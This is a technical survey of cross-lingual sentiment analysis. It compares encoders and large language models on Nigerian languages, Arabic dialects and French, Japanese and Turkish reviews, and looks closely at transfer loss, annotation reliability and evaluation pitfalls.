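Native speakers checked 100 machine-translated reviews in each language and judged that the sentiment survived in 92 per cent of the Hausa and Igbo reviews, 96 per cent of the Pidgin ones and 89.5 per cent of the Yoruba ones. But the translations scored poorly on BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, which rates overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. The score was only 3.5 for Yoruba and 13.6 for Hausa.

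A review's sentiment often survives mistranslation because the reviewer repeats it. In one Yoruba translation, a viewer who loved every second of a film became someone who enjoyed every second of making it, but the review was still positive.

Figures of speech and short verdicts are more easily lost in translation. A warning not to stab your wallet in the heart with a film called "Dagger" became advice not to kill your money with it, and the translation dropped "Definitely not recommended". In Igbo, a complaint about fifty minutes of advertising for a holiday resort became an instruction to do certain things in order to leave. A Yoruba translation of a review that began "Funny Funny Funny" was a meaningless string of syllables.

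A translation can also reverse a review by dropping one sentence. One reviewer called a romance nice and beautiful but disliked how little it showed of its Nigerian and Indian surroundings. The Igbo and Pidgin translations both kept only the complaint. The raters judged that the sentiment was lost in Igbo but preserved in Pidgin, so the percentages depend partly on who did the rating. The raters agreed almost perfectly about sentiment in Hausa and Igbo, but only moderately in Pidgin and Yoruba.

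A classifier can tolerate such errors in its training data because it learns from many reviews. Suppose a word is nine times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and translation reverses the sentiment of 8 per cent of each. The ratio falls to

(9 × 0.92 + 1 × 0.08) / (1 × 0.92 + 9 × 0.08) = 5.1,

which is weaker evidence but still points the right way.

Many users instead translate their own texts into English for an English tool. That is riskier, because nothing averages out the errors. If 8 per cent of the texts lose their sentiment in translation, the tool can only guess at those and will get about half of them wrong. That lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points, in addition to the tool's usual errors. The actual loss could differ, because the raters judged only translations out of English.

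### Tweets in four Nigerian languages

Transfer from English works much worse on ordinary tweets than on translated film reviews. *NaijaSenti* (Muhammad, Adelani and colleagues, 2022) contains about 30,000 tweets in each of the same four languages, labelled by native speakers. It compares models trained on a language's own tweets with models trained on English tweets from the SemEval competition. The table gives AfriBERTa's weighted F1, which is the average of the labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is.

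| | Hausa | Igbo | Pidgin | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own model | 81.0 | 81.2 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Trained on English tweets | 58.4 | 47.7 | 50.5 | 43.1 |
| Transfer loss | 22.6 | 33.5 | 20.4 | 37.1 |

The average loss is 28 points. AfriBERTa's lack of English cannot be the main reason, because mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder that covers English, lost 30. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the film reviews have two labels and a different measure of accuracy, but the difference in measure is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

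These tweets are also further from English tweets than a translated review is from its original. About 43 per cent of the Igbo tweets are mixed with English, as are smaller shares of the Hausa and Yoruba tweets. The line between neutral and positive may also differ between collections.

In Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, 100 labelled tweets in the local language were enough to beat the model trained on all 11,763 English tweets, and about 1,000 raised the score to 70.

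The tweets also contain a kind of ambiguity that English tools rarely have to handle. Yoruba uses accents to mark tone, and many people leave them out online. Without accents, "Awon omo fo abo" can mean either "the children washed the dishes" or "the children broke the dishes". In Igbo, a sentence without accents or punctuation can be a compliment on someone's maturity or a question about whether they will ever talk sense. The annotators marked such tweets as indeterminate when the context didn't help, and the researchers left those out of the three-label data, so published scores for Yoruba and Igbo exclude some of the hardest texts.

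Even on the remaining tweets, the models may be scoring nearly as high as the labels allow. Three new annotators relabelled 200 tweets per language, and their majority vote matched the original label for 75 per cent of the Hausa tweets, 76 per cent of the Igbo, 78 per cent of the Pidgin and 85 per cent of the Yoruba. The models' scores are in the same range.

### Nigerian Pidgin and the English lexicon

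Many Pidgin words look English but mean something else. Oyewusi, Adekanmbi and Akinsande (2020), in *Semantic Enrichment of Nigerian Pidgin English for Contextual Sentiment Classification*, give the examples "ginger", which expresses motivation, and "tank", which expresses gratitude. They translated entries of VADER's lexicon into Pidgin and added 300 words, such as "kasala" (trouble), whose score is an average of VADER's scores for "riot", "riots" and "trouble".

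They print VADER's scores for seven tweets before and after the change to its lexicon. The original lexicon gave four of them a score of 0, although a Pidgin speaker had labelled three positive and one negative. It gave two others the wrong sign. One of these, a complaint about the footballer Greenwood, scored 0.34, which is what VADER's formula gives for a single word worth 1.4, presumably "play". With the new words, VADER's labels for all seven tweets matched the speaker's.

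Missing words therefore caused more errors than misleading words here, as they did between kinds of product review. But seven chosen examples are weak evidence, and the study gives no accuracy for the full set of about 14,000 tweets.

Encoders have the same difficulty to a lesser degree, which varies with the text. The model trained on English Nollywood reviews came within about 2 points of the one trained on Pidgin. The translated reviews keep many English words of praise, as in "e show plenti promise". On tweets, models trained on English lost 15 to 20 points, depending on the encoder.

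The mix of labels probably explains part of that difference. In the three-label version of NaijaSenti, 55 per cent of the Pidgin tweets are negative and 12 per cent are neutral, whereas about 16 per cent of SemEval's English training tweets are negative. A model trained on the English tweets will therefore tend to label too few Pidgin tweets negative. The label-mix correction of Chen and colleagues should reduce this error.

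Some Pidgin phrases, like the English sentence "It put me to sleep in ten minutes", can be positive or negative depending on context. *Wazobia Eval* (Okoye, 2026) gives the example "You don try well well", which is congratulation when said to the first graduate in a family and sarcasm when said to a mechanic who has damaged a customer's car.

### Pre-training on the target's languages

*AfriSenti* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023) extends NaijaSenti to 14 languages and more than 110,000 tweets, which native speakers labelled. It adds Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, Twi, Xitsonga, Mozambican Portuguese, and Algerian and Moroccan Arabic.

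XLM-R is an encoder pre-trained on about 100 languages, and AfroXLMR is the same encoder after further pre-training on African languages. Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned both on each language's own labelled tweets. The large versions of the two differ only in the unlabelled text they have seen, so comparing their scores shows directly what pre-training contributes. The table gives average scores for the 12 languages with training data, grouped by which encoder's pre-training covered them.

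| Languages | Covered by | XLM-R | AfroXLMR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Pidgin, Yoruba | AfroXLMR only | 65.5 | 73.2 | 7.8 |
| Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Algerian and Moroccan Arabic | Both | 64.1 | 66.1 | 2.0 |
| Twi, Xitsonga | Neither | 51.8 | 55.8 | 4.0 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | XLM-R only | 71.6 | 71.6 | 0.0 |

The gain was largest for languages new to XLM-R, reaching 14.9 points for Kinyarwanda and 11.7 for Yoruba. Pre-training gives related words similar representations, so the model can learn from a labelled tweet about words that never occur in the labelled data. Pidgin gained only 1.5 points, probably because XLM-R could already use its English. *Low-Resource Cross-Lingual Adaptive Training for Nigerian Pidgin* (2023) likewise found that an English model translated into Pidgin better than its multilingual counterpart.

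Results improved for Twi and Xitsonga, although neither encoder was pretrained on them. Both languages belong to the same broad family as Igbo, Yoruba and Kinyarwanda, which may have helped, but two languages are too few to be sure.

The kind of text used in pre-training matters as well as the language. XLM-T, a version of XLM-R with further pre-training on tweets, averaged 64.7, compared with 63.9 for the AfroXLMR model of the same size. It did best on the Arabic varieties and Portuguese, which its pre-training tweets covered. Pre-training on more languages does not make up for having too little text in each. In the SemEval competition built on this collection, one team found that an encoder pre-trained on more than 500 African languages did worse than AfroXLMR, which was pre-trained on 17.

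The SemEval-2023 Task 12 competition drew 44 teams (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023). The winners of the single-language task started from AfroXLMR and continued its pre-training, first on general text in the target language and then on the tweets. Their average score was 71.3, compared with the organisers' 67.2. A team that worked only on Pidgin and Yoruba pre-trained a model on those two languages and came first in Pidgin with 76.0.

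*Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) reports that further pre-training raised the average sentiment score across five African languages and English by only 0.5 to 1.6 points. Training a separate model for each language did barely better than adapting one model to many languages, 73.1 against 72.8, so a user who needs several languages loses little by using a single model.

### Oromo and Tigrinya without labelled tweets

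AfriSenti has too few tweets in Oromo and Tigrinya, two languages spoken in Ethiopia, to train on, so Muhammad and colleagues used those tweets to test transfer from the dataset's other languages. The table shows weighted F1 for AfroXLMR trained on a selection of source languages.

| Source | Training tweets | Oromo | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 14,173 | 47.1 | 68.6 |
| Igbo | 10,193 | 41.7 | 39.8 |
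| Yoruba | 8,523 | 39.2 | 67.1 |
| Amharic | 5,985 | 46.5 | 62.6 |
| Twi | 3,482 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,303 | 43.6 | 64.8 |
| All 12 languages together | – | 42.0 | 66.4 |

Neither relatedness nor the amount of data predicts which source language works best. Amharic is closely related to Tigrinya and shares its script, but Hausa and Yoruba, which use Latin letters, were better sources for Tigrinya. Kinyarwanda and Twi had almost equal numbers of tweets but very different results. The Twi model scored about as well on Oromo as a program that gives every tweet the same label and is right a quarter of the time. Pooling all 12 languages did not beat Hausa alone, although pooling helped with product reviews.

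The competing teams improved little on these figures. The best team averaged 58.2 over the two languages, compared with 57.9 for the organisers' Hausa model, and no team beat that model on Oromo.

Poor labels may explain much of the trouble with Oromo. Its two annotators had a kappa of 0.20, using a version that sets chance agreement at one third for three labels, which means they chose the same label for fewer than half of the tweets. For Tigrinya, kappa was 0.51, which means they agreed on about two thirds of the tweets. A more experienced person decided the final labels, but a test set with so much disagreement cannot show clearly how well a model transfers.

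### Large language models on the same collections

A user without labelled texts could also classify sentiment with a large language model. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023, since updated with newer models) combines AfriSenti and NollySenti into one sentiment score. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached an F1 of 68.3 and GPT-4o 68.0, compared with 72.1 for AfroXLMR fine-tuned on labelled texts. The best open models, Gemma 2 and Aya-101, reached 63.4.

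The 4-point gap is a favourable estimate, because Ojo and colleagues tried five prompts and reported the best. Gemini averaged 65.4 and GPT-4o 64.6 across the five, which is closer to what someone with no labels for choosing a prompt would get. Adding five labelled examples to the prompt raised Gemini's score by about 2 points but did not improve GPT-4o's.

Across seven other tasks, such as reading comprehension and translation, the models' scores rose with the amount of text in each language on the web. Of the African languages, Swahili, with over 2.4 gigabytes, scored highest and Wolof, with 5 megabytes, lowest. On those tasks GPT-4.1, from April 2025, averaged 67.0 in African languages, one point more than GPT-4o, and 81.0 in English.

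Okoye tested a more recent model, GPT-5.5, on 16 Pidgin sentences, one for each of 16 emotions. It got 7 right, and guessing at random would get about one right. With so few sentences, its true accuracy could be between about 20 and 70 per cent. Some of its errors, such as confusing joy with pride, would not affect polarity, and the test did not include the context needed to interpret sentences like "You don try well well".

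The 2024 models thus still performed worse than fine-tuned encoders. Okoye's pilot is too small, and its task too different, to show whether newer models have closed the gap.

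## Arabic dialects

The Algerian and Moroccan Arabic in AfriSenti belong to a much larger family of dialects. Arabic is the official language of 22 countries, which share one written form, Modern Standard Arabic, for news, books and official business. Hardly anyone speaks it at home. People grow up with a dialect instead, and a Moroccan and a Saudi may not understand each other's dialects. People mostly spoke the dialects until social media, where they now write them without an agreed spelling.

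The table gives a few everyday verdicts in a simplified Latin transcription.

| | "good" | "not good" | "I didn't like it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | jayyid | laysa jayyidan | lam yu'jibni |
| Egyptian | kuwayyis | mish kuwayyis | ma agabnish |
| Gulf | zen | mu zen | ma ajabni |
| Moroccan | mezyan | mashi mezyan | ma jebnish |

A lexicon compiled from newspapers would contain "jayyid", the Standard Arabic word for "good", but probably not the Egyptian "kuwayyis" or the Moroccan "mezyan". Standard Arabic negates a verb with a separate word before it, while Egyptians and Moroccans put "ma" before the verb and attach "-sh" to its end. Many writers run the whole phrase together, so a program that splits text at spaces treats it as one unknown word. Moroccans may also write such a phrase in Latin letters, as in "ma3jebnich" ("I didn't like it"), where the 3 stands for a consonant that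 English lacks.

Some words have different meanings in different Arabic dialects. In Morocco "mashi" means "not", but in Egypt the same written word means "okay", so a classifier trained on Egyptian comments could take the Moroccan phrase "mashi mezyan" ("not good") for faint praise. "Afia" means "health" in most Arab countries but "fire" in Morocco.

### Scores from separate collections

ArSarcasm-v2, a dataset that Abu Farha, Zaghouani and Magdy prepared for a 2021 competition, was an early chance to compare sentiment tools by dialect. It contains more than 15,000 tweets labeled for sarcasm, sentiment and dialect, but most are in standard Arabic and very few are from North Africa.

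*DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) combined eight existing collections to get sentiment data for nine varieties of Arabic. The highest F1 score that any model reached on each variety ranged from 58.9 for South Levantine, the Arabic of Jordan and its neighbours, to 94.6 for Tunisian.

These scores do not rank the dialects by difficulty, because the collections differ in almost everything else. One covers Saudi banks during the Covid-19 pandemic, and another contains reviews of services in Lebanon. Some have only positive and negative labels, while others add "neutral" or "objective". *Sentiment Analysis on Arabic Dialects* (Nwesri, Shinber and Sharif, 2025) cites a comparison with the same problem, in which the Arabic model hULMonA reached 95 per cent on hotel reviews in standard and Gulf Arabic but only 50 per cent on Levantine tweets. That gap could come from the dialect,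 the change from reviews to tweets, or the labels.

### The same texts in several dialects

A parallel test set, like the translated Nollywood reviews, removes most of these differences because only the wording changes between dialects. Faisal and colleagues suggest using such data for fair comparisons, and they built a set for the related task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They machine-translated 5,010 English examples into several varieties and tested XLM-R, which they had trained on the English originals. Its F1 score was 73.9 in standard Arabic, 68.9 in Najdi (a dialect of central Saudi Arabia), 65.7 in Egyptian, 58.1 in Moroccan and 50.2 in Tunisian.

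Some of those differences may come from translation errors. Nobody corrected the sentences, and the translation program may well be worse at Tunisian than at standard Arabic.

For *Evaluating Large Language Models on Sentiment Analysis in Arabic Dialects*, Alharbi, Ezzini and colleagues (2025) selected 538 sentences from standard Arabic hotel reviews on sites such as Booking.com and TripAdvisor. They used a translation model to translate the sentences into Saudi dialect and Darija, the Arabic of Morocco. Native speakers then checked and corrected the translations so that each was natural and kept its sentiment.

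Alharbi, Chafik and colleagues (2025), in *AHaSIS*, describe a competition that used the Saudi and Moroccan versions. Teams received 430 labelled reviews per dialect for training and 108 for testing. The twelve entries scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every text has exactly one label. The winning team averaged the outputs of three encoders, one pre-trained on tweets in many dialects, one on Saudi text and one on Moroccan text.

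With 216 test texts, a score near 0.8 is uncertain by about 0.05 either way. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the texts are 108 reviews, each in two dialects, and a system that misclassifies a review in one dialect is likely to misclassify it in the other. Most of the ranking could therefore be due to chance.

The organisers planned to compare the dialects, but their overall scores combine them. Nwesri and colleagues, who came third, reported separate figures for each dialect. They fine-tuned six encoders on one dialect at a time and tested each on other reviews in the same dialect. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

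| Encoder | Pre-training text | Saudi | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | Mainly formal Arabic | 73.3 | 70.9 |
| AraBERT-Twitter, base | Also tweets | 81.4 | 76.7 |
| AraBERT-Twitter, large | Also tweets | 84.9 | 76.7 |
| MARBERTv2 | Tweets in many dialects | 80.2 | 77.9 |
| QARiB | Tweets and other text | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| DarijaBERT | Moroccan | 73.3 | 69.8 |

The average score is 77.7 per cent for Saudi and 74.2 per cent for Moroccan. Each model was tested on the dialect it was trained on, so the 3.5-point gap is not a loss from moving a model between dialects. Each test set seems to have held 86 reviews, so a single review changes a score by more than a point.

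DarijaBERT did worse on Moroccan Arabic than the encoders trained on tweets in many dialects. *From FusHa to Folk* (2026) offers a likely reason. It compares models of standard Arabic, several dialects and single dialects on three tasks, including sentiment, and finds that the single-dialect models do best only if they were pre-trained on a lot of dialect text.

Splitting parallel data at random can inflate test scores. Nwesri and colleagues trained MARBERTv2 on both dialects together and held back a fifth of the training reviews. The model scored 88.4 per cent on that fifth but 79.2 per cent on the competition's own test set. If they split at random, about four in five of the held-back reviews had a translation among the training texts, with the correct label. They had also chosen the training settings that did best on the held-back reviews, which raises such a score too. A user should keep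 all versions of a review on the same side of the split.

### What translated reviews leave out

A Moroccan guest writing a review from scratch might mix in French, use a local proverb, or complain about something a Saudi guest would not mention. A translated review stays close to the original, as the Nollywood translations did, so it probably contains less dialect than the guest's own text would. Machine translation reduces the dialect further, because people correcting the output tend to fix errors but leave unusual wording alone.

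Alharbi, Ezzini and colleagues also removed punctuation and shortened stretched words before translating. People who write dialect online often use both for emphasis, as the English writers of VADER's tweets did. The 3.5-point gap is therefore best taken as the effect of vocabulary and grammar in tidy text. The gap could be larger on real comments, but a parallel collection can't be used to measure how much larger.

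Supplementing the training data can restore some of what translation removes. In *Arabic-Centric Large Language Models for Dialectal Arabic Sentiment Analysis Task*, Alahmari, Atwell and colleagues (2025) collected 698 Saudi proverbs with sentiment labels and trained an encoder on them together with the hotel reviews. The encoder scored 0.75 in AHaSIS and placed ninth, so the proverbs gave no clear advantage on this test, perhaps because the translated reviews contain few proverbs.

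Another team added a hand-made dialect lexicon and extra training texts to AraBERT, which raised its score from 0.56 to 0.74, according to *Proceedings of the Shared Task on Sentiment Analysis for Arabic Dialects* (2025). But Nwesri and colleagues got 0.71 to 0.73 with plain AraBERT, although on different test reviews, so much of the gain may be due to a poorly tuned baseline.

### Training on one variety and testing on another

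Sentiment classifiers trained on standard Arabic or one dialect can lose accuracy on another dialect. In an early study from 2017, summarised in *ANUBHUTI* (2025), Mdhaffar and colleagues labelled 17,000 Tunisian Facebook comments and compared classifiers trained on them with classifiers trained on standard Arabic or other dialects. The classifiers trained on Tunisian did significantly better. The other training sets came from other sources, so differences in subject or platform may explain part of the gap.

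Neighbouring dialects are a more promising source of training data. *DialectSentEval 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which teams had to classify Lebanese texts without labelled Lebanese examples. Two teams found that models trained on Jordanian transferred well. Lebanese and Jordanian are both Levantine dialects and share many words.

The winning team used two techniques and finished 4.57 points of macro-F1 ahead of the next team. During training, it made small changes to the numbers that represent each word, chosen to mislead the model, so that the model learned to give the same label despite slight differences in wording. It also had its model label the unlabelled Lebanese texts, then trained it again on those labels. The second technique requires the test texts in advance, so it suits a company with a fixed archive of comments better than one that must label new comments as they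 arrive.

The best encoders in this competition had also trained on large amounts of dialect text from social media. They beat both encoders trained on standard Arabic and large language models given no examples.

### Large language models by dialect

Alharbi, Ezzini and colleagues fine-tuned three open language models on the hotel reviews and tested each in standard, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic. They wrote the instructions in standard Arabic, in the dialect of the review, or in English. The table shows macro-F1 in per cent.

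| Model | Language of the instructions | Standard | Saudi | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Standard | 73 | 74 | 79 |
| Qwen 2.5 | The review's dialect | – | 64 | 75 |
| Llama 3 | Standard | 73 | 72 | 75 |
| Llama 3 | The review's dialect | – | 67 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Standard | 69 | 54 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The review's dialect | – | 71 | 64 |

With standard instructions, Qwen and Llama scored at least as well on Moroccan as on the standard originals. Only DeepSeek scored much lower on the dialects. Each test set held about 108 reviews, so each score is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The results therefore do not show that Moroccan is easier, but they do rule out a very large drop in scores on Moroccan, at least for Qwen and Llama on translated reviews.

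In tests by Alharbi, Ezzini and colleagues, instructions written in the review's dialect improved overall scores only for DeepSeek, whose F1 on neutral Saudi reviews rose from 13 to 55. Qwen and Llama scored lower with them on both Saudi and Moroccan reviews, although the paper concludes that dialect instructions consistently help. Llama's scores for individual labels on Moroccan reviews did rise, from an average of 51 to 75, but this is almost the reverse of its overall scores, so at least one of the two sets of figures must be wrong.

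Qwen's scores fell to between 24 and 28 per cent on all three varieties of Arabic when the instructions were in English. They fell as much on standard Arabic as on the dialects, so the cause must be the instructions or the fine-tuning. Llama still scored 66 to 71 per cent with English instructions.

The models often classified neutral remarks about value for money as positive and politely worded complaints as neutral. Neither error depends on dialect words, and a human reader could make both.

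Models that had not been fine-tuned did worse than encoders in AHaSIS. Alharbi, Chafik and colleagues list scores including 0.74 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and lower scores for three models built for Arabic: ALLaM (0.70), AceGPT (0.68) and Jais (0.65). GPT-4o scored 0.69 for one team and 0.76 for another, which gave it the most similar labelled reviews as examples, each with an explanation. The choice of prompt made as much difference as the choice of model.

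These models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones handle the dialects better. *Beyond Understanding* (2025) tested models on figurative language, and Claude Sonnet 4 had an accuracy of at least 0.90 in standard Arabic and each of 19 national varieties. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 0.75 for Mauritania, Yemen and Tunisia. Most scores are multiples of 0.05, which suggests that the test had few questions per country.

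Language models remain weak on local knowledge. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 on 31 questions in Saudi dialect about things people learn from living in Saudi Arabia. Expert markers counted 466 errors, or nearly four per answer if each model answered each question once. Judging a review's polarity is much easier than answering such questions, but interpreting the remark about the number 9 bus depends on this kind of knowledge.

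### Country as a stand-in for dialect

People who build datasets often infer a writer's dialect from the writer's country, as Srirag and colleagues did for English. This works poorly for Arabic because Arabic speakers everywhere switch between dialect and the standard language. In a collection of 1,400 sentences whose writers named the dialect themselves, 482, or about a third, were in standard Arabic. The share of standard Arabic also varies by country. *ANUBHUTI* reports that in a 2017 collection of tweets from 12 countries, Egyptian tweets were highly dialectal and Emirati tweets were closer to the standard. A tool trained on newspapers might score higher on the Emirati tweets than on the Egyptian ones because they contain less dialect, not because the Emirati dialect is easier.

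Similar Arabic dialects also cross national borders, and one country can contain several different dialects. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (2025) tested the usual practice of sorting Arabic into separate regional or national dialects by having speakers of 11 national dialects judge tweets from 14 countries. It concludes that this practice is an oversimplification. It also warns that some local varieties, such as Sa'idi in Egypt, are rare online, and its tweets include no Arabic written in Latin letters, which is common in North Africa.

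For someone choosing a tool, the amount of dialect in the texts is probably more useful to know than the country they come from. A user can estimate it by having an Arabic speaker read a hundred of the texts.

### Labellers from another region

Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) used the 1,400 sentences to study labellers in *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*. They chose these sentences because the writers had stated whether each one was sarcastic, which gave a reliable answer to compare the labels with. They recruited 22 Arabic speakers online and had five of them label every sentence for sarcasm and dialect.

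Labellers often got the dialect wrong. Egyptians recognised 88 per cent of Egyptian sentences but also called more than half of the Levantine, Gulf, North African and standard sentences Egyptian. Levantine speakers recognised only 29 per cent of Levantine sentences and mistook 40 per cent for Gulf Arabic. Dialect labels that crowd workers assign to tweets are therefore unreliable too.

The next table gives the F1 score for finding sarcasm, with the number of labellers in brackets.

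| | Egyptian text | Levantine text | Gulf text | North African text | Standard text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic sentences | 25% | 13% | 6% | 39% | 3% |
| Egyptian labellers (11) | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Levantine labellers (6) | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Gulf labeller (1) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| North African labellers (4) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

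Egyptian labellers score far lower on Gulf text than on Egyptian text. As with the Indian Reddit comments, much of that drop comes from sarcasm being rarer in the Gulf text. A labeller who spotted 60 per cent of sarcastic sentences and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others in every dialect would score 0.63 on the Egyptian text, 0.37 on the Gulf text and 0.27 on the Standard Arabic text. It is therefore fairer to compare labellers on the same text.

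On Egyptian and Levantine text, speakers of other dialects did about as well as native speakers. On Gulf text, Egyptians scored 0.27 and North Africans 0.22, compared with 0.40 for the Gulf speaker. On North African text, Egyptians scored 0.53 and North Africans 0.74, though Levantine speakers matched the North Africans. The Gulf text contains only ten sarcastic sentences and the study had one Gulf labeller, so these gaps are suggestive at best.

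These misreadings matter because half the labellers were Egyptian. Many projects recruit any Arabic speaker, and if their pools look like this one, Egyptian readings will dominate the labels for Gulf text. A tool trained on those labels would learn the misreadings, and a test labelled by the same pool would not catch them. Sentiment labels would be wrong wherever missing a joke reverses the polarity.

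People who don't speak a dialect can also find more hostility in it than the writer intended. Bergman and Diab (2022), in *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic*, argue for matching labellers to dialects. In their study of hate speech, people judged sentences in their own dialect more leniently. Outsiders have similarly read anger into tweets in African American English.

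Finding native speakers of every dialect to label data is expensive, and many sentences do not need them. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) proposes automatically scoring how far each sentence departs from Modern Standard Arabic. Any Arabic speaker can label the sentences with low scores, so only those with high scores need a labeller from the right region.

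## Large language models on French, Japanese and Turkish

A prompted large language model has no single source domain or language, so it could in principle avoid the transfer loss. The evidence so far is mixed. The 2024 models did worse than fine-tuned encoders on African languages, but the larger models in Klinger's emotion tests came close to encoders fine-tuned on the target. Several 2026 studies test newer models on languages with very different amounts of text on the web.

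### French and Japanese reviews

*Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 500 French and 500 Japanese reviews from a public collection of Amazon reviews. Half had four or five stars and counted as positive, and the other half had one or two and counted as negative. The models were asked to answer with one word, "positive" or "negative".

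They compared these models with a ready-made version of the encoder mDeBERTa, a natural language inference model like those Alfayez and Binkhonain tried on developers' messages. It chose between the statements "The sentiment is positive" and "The sentiment is negative". Like the other models, it had not been trained on labelled reviews.

The language models scored between 95.4 and 96.8 per cent in both French and Japanese, and no model's two scores differed by more than 0.6 points. The encoder scored 92.2 per cent in French and 88.4 in Japanese, a gap only just larger than chance would produce with 500 reviews per language. The study did not include a model trained on French or Japanese reviews, so the transfer loss cannot be calculated. But even a perfect model would score only about 4 points higher than the language models.

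The errors are less even than the totals suggest. The table shows the percentage of each kind of review that each model labelled correctly.

| Model | French, positive | French, negative | Japanese, positive | Japanese, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 92.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.6 | 99.2 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 99.2 | 94.4 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 96.8 |

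In French, each language model mislabelled 2 of the 250 negative reviews and 14 to 21 of the positive ones. The encoder made both errors about equally often in French, but in Japanese it labelled 39 negative reviews positive and 19 positive reviews negative.

Rajiv and colleagues conclude that the language models have a negative bias in French and none in Japanese. The bias in French is well supported, but its absence in Japanese is doubtful. All three models also did slightly better on negative reviews in Japanese, and with 250 reviews of each kind, the difference between the two languages is within the margin of error. For the encoder, that difference is just outside the margin.

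The researchers then read the misclassified reviews. Of the positive French reviews that a language model labelled negative, 67 to 79 per cent contained a word such as "mais" (but), "problème" or "malheureusement" (unfortunately). Most came from satisfied customers who mentioned a fault. In Japanese, 38 of the 39 complaints that the encoder missed were indirect or opened with praise, as in "The design is good, but...". The language models labelled 82 to 85 per cent of the 39 correctly.

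Polite criticism is a plausible cause of the encoder's errors, but the researchers didn't count the same features in the reviews the models classified correctly. "Mais" is one of the most common words in French, and if two thirds of all four-star reviews contain it, its presence in the errors explains little. Some of the French errors may also come from the labels. A customer can give four stars and write only about a fault, and a reader who can't see the stars would also call that text negative.

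Combining the three language models would not help much, since any two of them gave the same answers on more than 98 per cent of the reviews. The encoder shared only about a quarter of its errors with them. Rajiv and colleagues calculate that the four models together could reach 98 per cent accuracy, but only if someone always knew which model was right.

### What lopsided errors do to a total

Lopsided errors matter most to users who only count labels. GPT-5.4 labels 91.6 per cent of positive French reviews positive, and 0.8 per cent of negative ones. If 80 per cent of a shop's French reviews are really positive, the formula for the measured share gives

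0.80 × 0.916 + 0.20 × 0.008 = 0.734,

or about 73 per cent. The shop would see 27 per cent of its customers complaining instead of 20, and one in four of the reviews in the complaints pile would be positive.

The less accurate encoder comes closer to the true share of positive reviews here. The table gives the measured share, in per cent, for two true shares.

| True share | GPT-5.4, French | GPT-5.4, Japanese | mDeBERTa, French | mDeBERTa, Japanese |
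|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.2 | 48.4 | 49.8 | 54.0 |
| 80 | 73.4 | 76.0 | 75.1 | 77.0 |

If customers in both countries were equally satisfied, GPT-5.4 would also show the Japanese ones as 2 to 3 points happier. This false gap is small compared with those in earlier sections, but a company that tracks satisfaction by country might act on it.

The correction formula removes the error if the two rates hold for the shop's own reviews, but they may not. The study doesn't report whether most of the misread French reviews have four stars. If they do, the error rate depends on the mix of four- and five-star reviews, and the same model would misread a smaller share of these reviews for a shop where most have five stars.

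### Turkish reviews with a neutral label

Rajiv and colleagues left out three-star reviews, which removed most of the lukewarm ones. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) kept a neutral label in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, and their results favour fine-tuning. They collected 6,381 Turkish reviews from shopping sites, and two annotators labelled them positive, neutral or negative. They trained classical classifiers and Turkish encoders on 80 per cent of the reviews and prompted six language models, without examples, to label the rest. The test set had 1,274 reviews, 288 of them neutral.

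BERTurk, an encoder pre-trained on Turkish, did best, with an accuracy of 83.7 per cent. Logistic regression on word counts reached 79.6 per cent, ahead of the best prompted model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, at 77.3 per cent. GPT-OSS reached 79.0 per cent on the reviews it labelled, but it gave no label for 148 others, and counting those as errors lowers its accuracy to 69.9 per cent.

The table gives percentages. The last column is based on the same answers but excludes reviews that the annotators labeled neutral. The best prompted model has a transfer loss of 6.4 points, and the neutral reviews account for all of it.

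| Model | Accuracy, all reviews | Neutral reviews recognised | Accuracy, positive and negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, fine-tuned | 83.7 | 61 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 77.3 | 31 | 90.8 |
| Magibu (11 billion, built for Turkish) | 72.4 | 9 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 70.8 | 16 | 86.8 |

The last column still understates how well BERTurk tells praise from complaint, because it could also answer "neutral". When it called one of these reviews positive or negative, it was right 99.3 per cent of the time. Only about six of its 95 errors on these reviews confused praise with complaint, and the rest were "neutral" answers.

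The prompted models mostly labelled neutral reviews as positive. Llama did this with 70 per cent of them, which adds about 16 percentage points to the positive share of the whole test set. Magibu labelled only 3.5 per cent of all reviews neutral, although 22.6 per cent were. Either model would greatly overstate how many customers have a clearly positive or negative opinion.

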